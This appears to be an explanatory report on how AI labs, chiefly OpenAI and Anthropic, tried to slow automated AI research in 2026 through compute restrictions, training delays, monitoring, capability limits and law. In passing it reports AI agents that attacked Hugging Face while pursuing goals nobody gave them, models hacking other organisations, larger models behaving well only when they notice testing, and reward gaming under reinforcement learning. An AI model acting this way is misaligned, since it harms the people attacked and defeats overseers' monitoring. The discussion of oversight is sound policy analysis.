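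On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have "Critical" hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI published only these percentages, but they imply that the other models were using almost three times as much compute as Astra to begin with, because a 17.2% rise in their use offset 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's.

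| Share of the original compute | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction cut this work on Astra by more than half but the total by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable under new controls and that researchers will find other uses for it. The loss to research was probably larger than 2%, because researchers presumably thought the replacement experiments were less useful than the Astra ones, or they would have run them already. The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning, so they don't show what a restriction of several months would do.

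OpenAI also limited its staff's use of Astra for a time, but in September it reported that researchers' total use of coding agents was still increasing rapidly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, up from modest amounts at the start of the year. So OpenAI was probably automating more of its research even while it limited staff use of its best model.

A rule about one model mostly slows that model. To slow research automation itself, a rule would have to limit what agents may work on, or the chips would have to be used for something else. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes redirecting the chips. Its plan is to identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A lab that passed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers,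 building new applications, or making AI and society safer.

Having products could in some cases make it easier for a lab to slow its research automation. A lab with nothing to sell has to leave its spare chips idle, rent them out or give them to other researchers. Anthropic could use its spare chips to serve the customers it has kept waiting. But it could later spend the extra revenue on more chips for research, so moving compute to customers might only postpone the acceleration.

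A lab could also move some of its chips to safety research. In the sample week that Anthropic reported, safety got 6% of the company's research compute, so moving a tenth of the rest to safety would give safety researchers about two and a half times as much. In AI-driven research, safety's share was 12%, which suggests that agents could use at least some of the extra chips.

### What Anthropic has promised

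Anthropic used to have a stronger commitment to stop. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a pledge to stop building more capable tools if the company believed it could no longer control them and ensure they were safe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally. According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

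The change matters more now because Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach the policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks it already has, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands relative to the policy, according to ETV Bharat. If the report shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, the company will have to decide for itself whether to slow down.

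In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't name any evidence that would change his mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time, or to stop if he does.

The same essay, published on 30 November, announced two specific measures. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company also moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*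 reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Staff can still use it for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

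A lab loses little progress by waiting to use a new model, as long as people still do much of the research. Suppose the new model makes research 10% faster than the previous one did. Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait, so a 14-day delay sets them back less than a day and a half of progress, and a 90-day delay sets them back nine days.

If a model could build its successor in a week, a lab could produce about 17 generations a year with a 14-day wait before each new model could start work, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Older models could still do some research during the wait, so the limit would be imperfect, but it would slow a lab most when its research was most automated.

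### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic delayed anything, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic's October prospectus had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. A better method for training a model to follow instructions, for example, could easily count as both safety and capability work.

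Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI soon did the same. thezvi says neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

OpenAI's promises also leave the decision to the company. Its September report says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. That month Sam Altman said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a frontier model significantly more capable. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman thinks older policies, including OpenAI's own, focused too much on finished models and too little on their development.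 Unlike a test before release, a safety case required before training could stop a dangerous model from reaching the lab's researchers.

### The critics and Amodei's answer

On 18 November, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

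Amodei had answered many of the same criticisms in October, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin's list included the February decision, Anthropic's heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude's lead role in 26% of its AI development work. Amodei replied that the spending and the automation were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. In the reply, which thezvi reprints, he also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biology safeguards that drive away some scientists, a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and keeping Mythos-class models off general sale from February to June. He thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding those models back.

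These examples show that Anthropic will give up sales for safety. They are much weaker evidence that it will slow its research, because its own staff used Mythos Preview throughout the months the public could not buy it. The delay to pre-training is better evidence, since it holds back the company's own researchers as well as its customers.

### Why a lab may refuse to slow alone

A lab that slows down alone suffers all the disadvantages, while its rivals share any benefit to public safety. Its customers can switch to a better model, its investors expect growth, and it still has to pay for the chips it ordered. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

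Labs also have a safety argument for staying ahead. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that safer practices are possible and other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, Anthropic would lose influence over safety if it slowed down alone.

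If a lab would slow down once it was certain that its rivals had, it mainly needs a way to check on them. If it would instead use the opportunity to overtake them, checking is not enough and somebody has to enforce an agreement to slow down. Labs have an obvious reason to claim that they would slow down too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. As an example, it describes a September pause in training and testing OpenAI's most capable models, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost".

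The pauses of 2026 show that a lab can slow down alone for a few weeks. Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for its delay, as its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. Nobody has tested what would happen if a leading lab stopped for six months.

Security incidents have probably done more than any policy to make labs willing to slow down. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Because all four had incidents, none could easily blame the problem on a rival's carelessness.

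### Amodei's plan for slowing together

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to a shared limit on how much frontier capabilities grow each year. The idea attracted new interest after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons for the September proposal. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together toward goals nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

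He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had then. Today's models are capable enough to study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators**, which Anthropic adopted without waiting for other labs.
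- **Coordination among labs in democratic countries** on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree.
- **Coordination between governments**, including China's, as far as anyone can verify that each side is complying.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all expressed support, though not all for the same thing. Altman said that "pacing" meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, and that labs could start without a new law or an exemption from competition rules. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold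 new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would lengthen the release gap without slowing research automation. It might even speed up the automation, because a lab could use chips for research that would otherwise serve customers.

The two most important governments, those of the US and China, were hostile to the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

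President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and after release, to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and doesn't specify a common auditor or a standard way of testing. The accord could expose careless research, but it doesn't limit how fast a lab may automate its research.

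### What should a limit measure?

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Pachocki would use perplexity together with other measurements. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea about a week later. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, and later limits to move as safety techniques improve.

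One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that a better pre-trained model would normally have lower perplexity, even if it took no more compute to train. Much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently, as a METR employee quoted by thezvi points out, so a lab could build a much better model while staying under a compute limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses too much. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures he used, which compare each OpenAI model's pre-training loss with its score on Anthropic's capabilities index. Pre-training loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction.

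| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss.

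Kaplan also argues that labs could easily manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them to do more reinforcement learning, where badly designed scoring rules can teach a model to maximize its score at the expense of what people want. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pre-training also behaved somewhat better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). However, Kaplan warns that larger models are better at noticing when they are being tested, so they may behave better only during tests.

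These objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI's concern about monitoring is less complete. He accepts that stronger pre-trained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and suggests making the separate models that monitor them more capable. More capable monitors would help catch specific acts, such as tampering with a test, but might not detect a plan before the model acted on it.

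Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with embedded auditors, tests of whether the models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and a wait before a new model helps build its successor. The last two deal directly with research automation. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, does so only indirectly because it is weak evidence of how much of a lab's research the model does.

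### What the law requires

California has the most specific rules on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for its frontier models and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, every three months by default. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

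The act does not limit how much research a lab may automate, and each developer writes its own framework. Anthropic wrote one to comply with the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complained that it contains no binding rules on internal use, and Amodei again defended the need for flexibility.

The law's rules on internal use may also not cover some of Anthropic's most capable models. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer.

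The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, and its text is unclear about models that stay inside a lab. One explanatory passage says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. A lab could argue that this exclusion covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily and the company never planned to sell.

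The United States has no equivalent federal law, though Anthropic has proposed several versions of one. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that publishing safety practices was no longer enough and that automated AI research could make other risks worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for automated AI research, which went further than an executive order Trump had issued.

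A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn was less popular with safety advocates. Calvin said it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. In the November essay, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule.

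In that essay, Amodei makes the proposal that would affect research automation most directly. Besides the wait of 60 to 90 days, he wants the law to block labs from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match. A ban on deployment alone would still let a lab use the model in its own research, so the effect on research automation depends largely on whether Congress would also regulate training and internal use.
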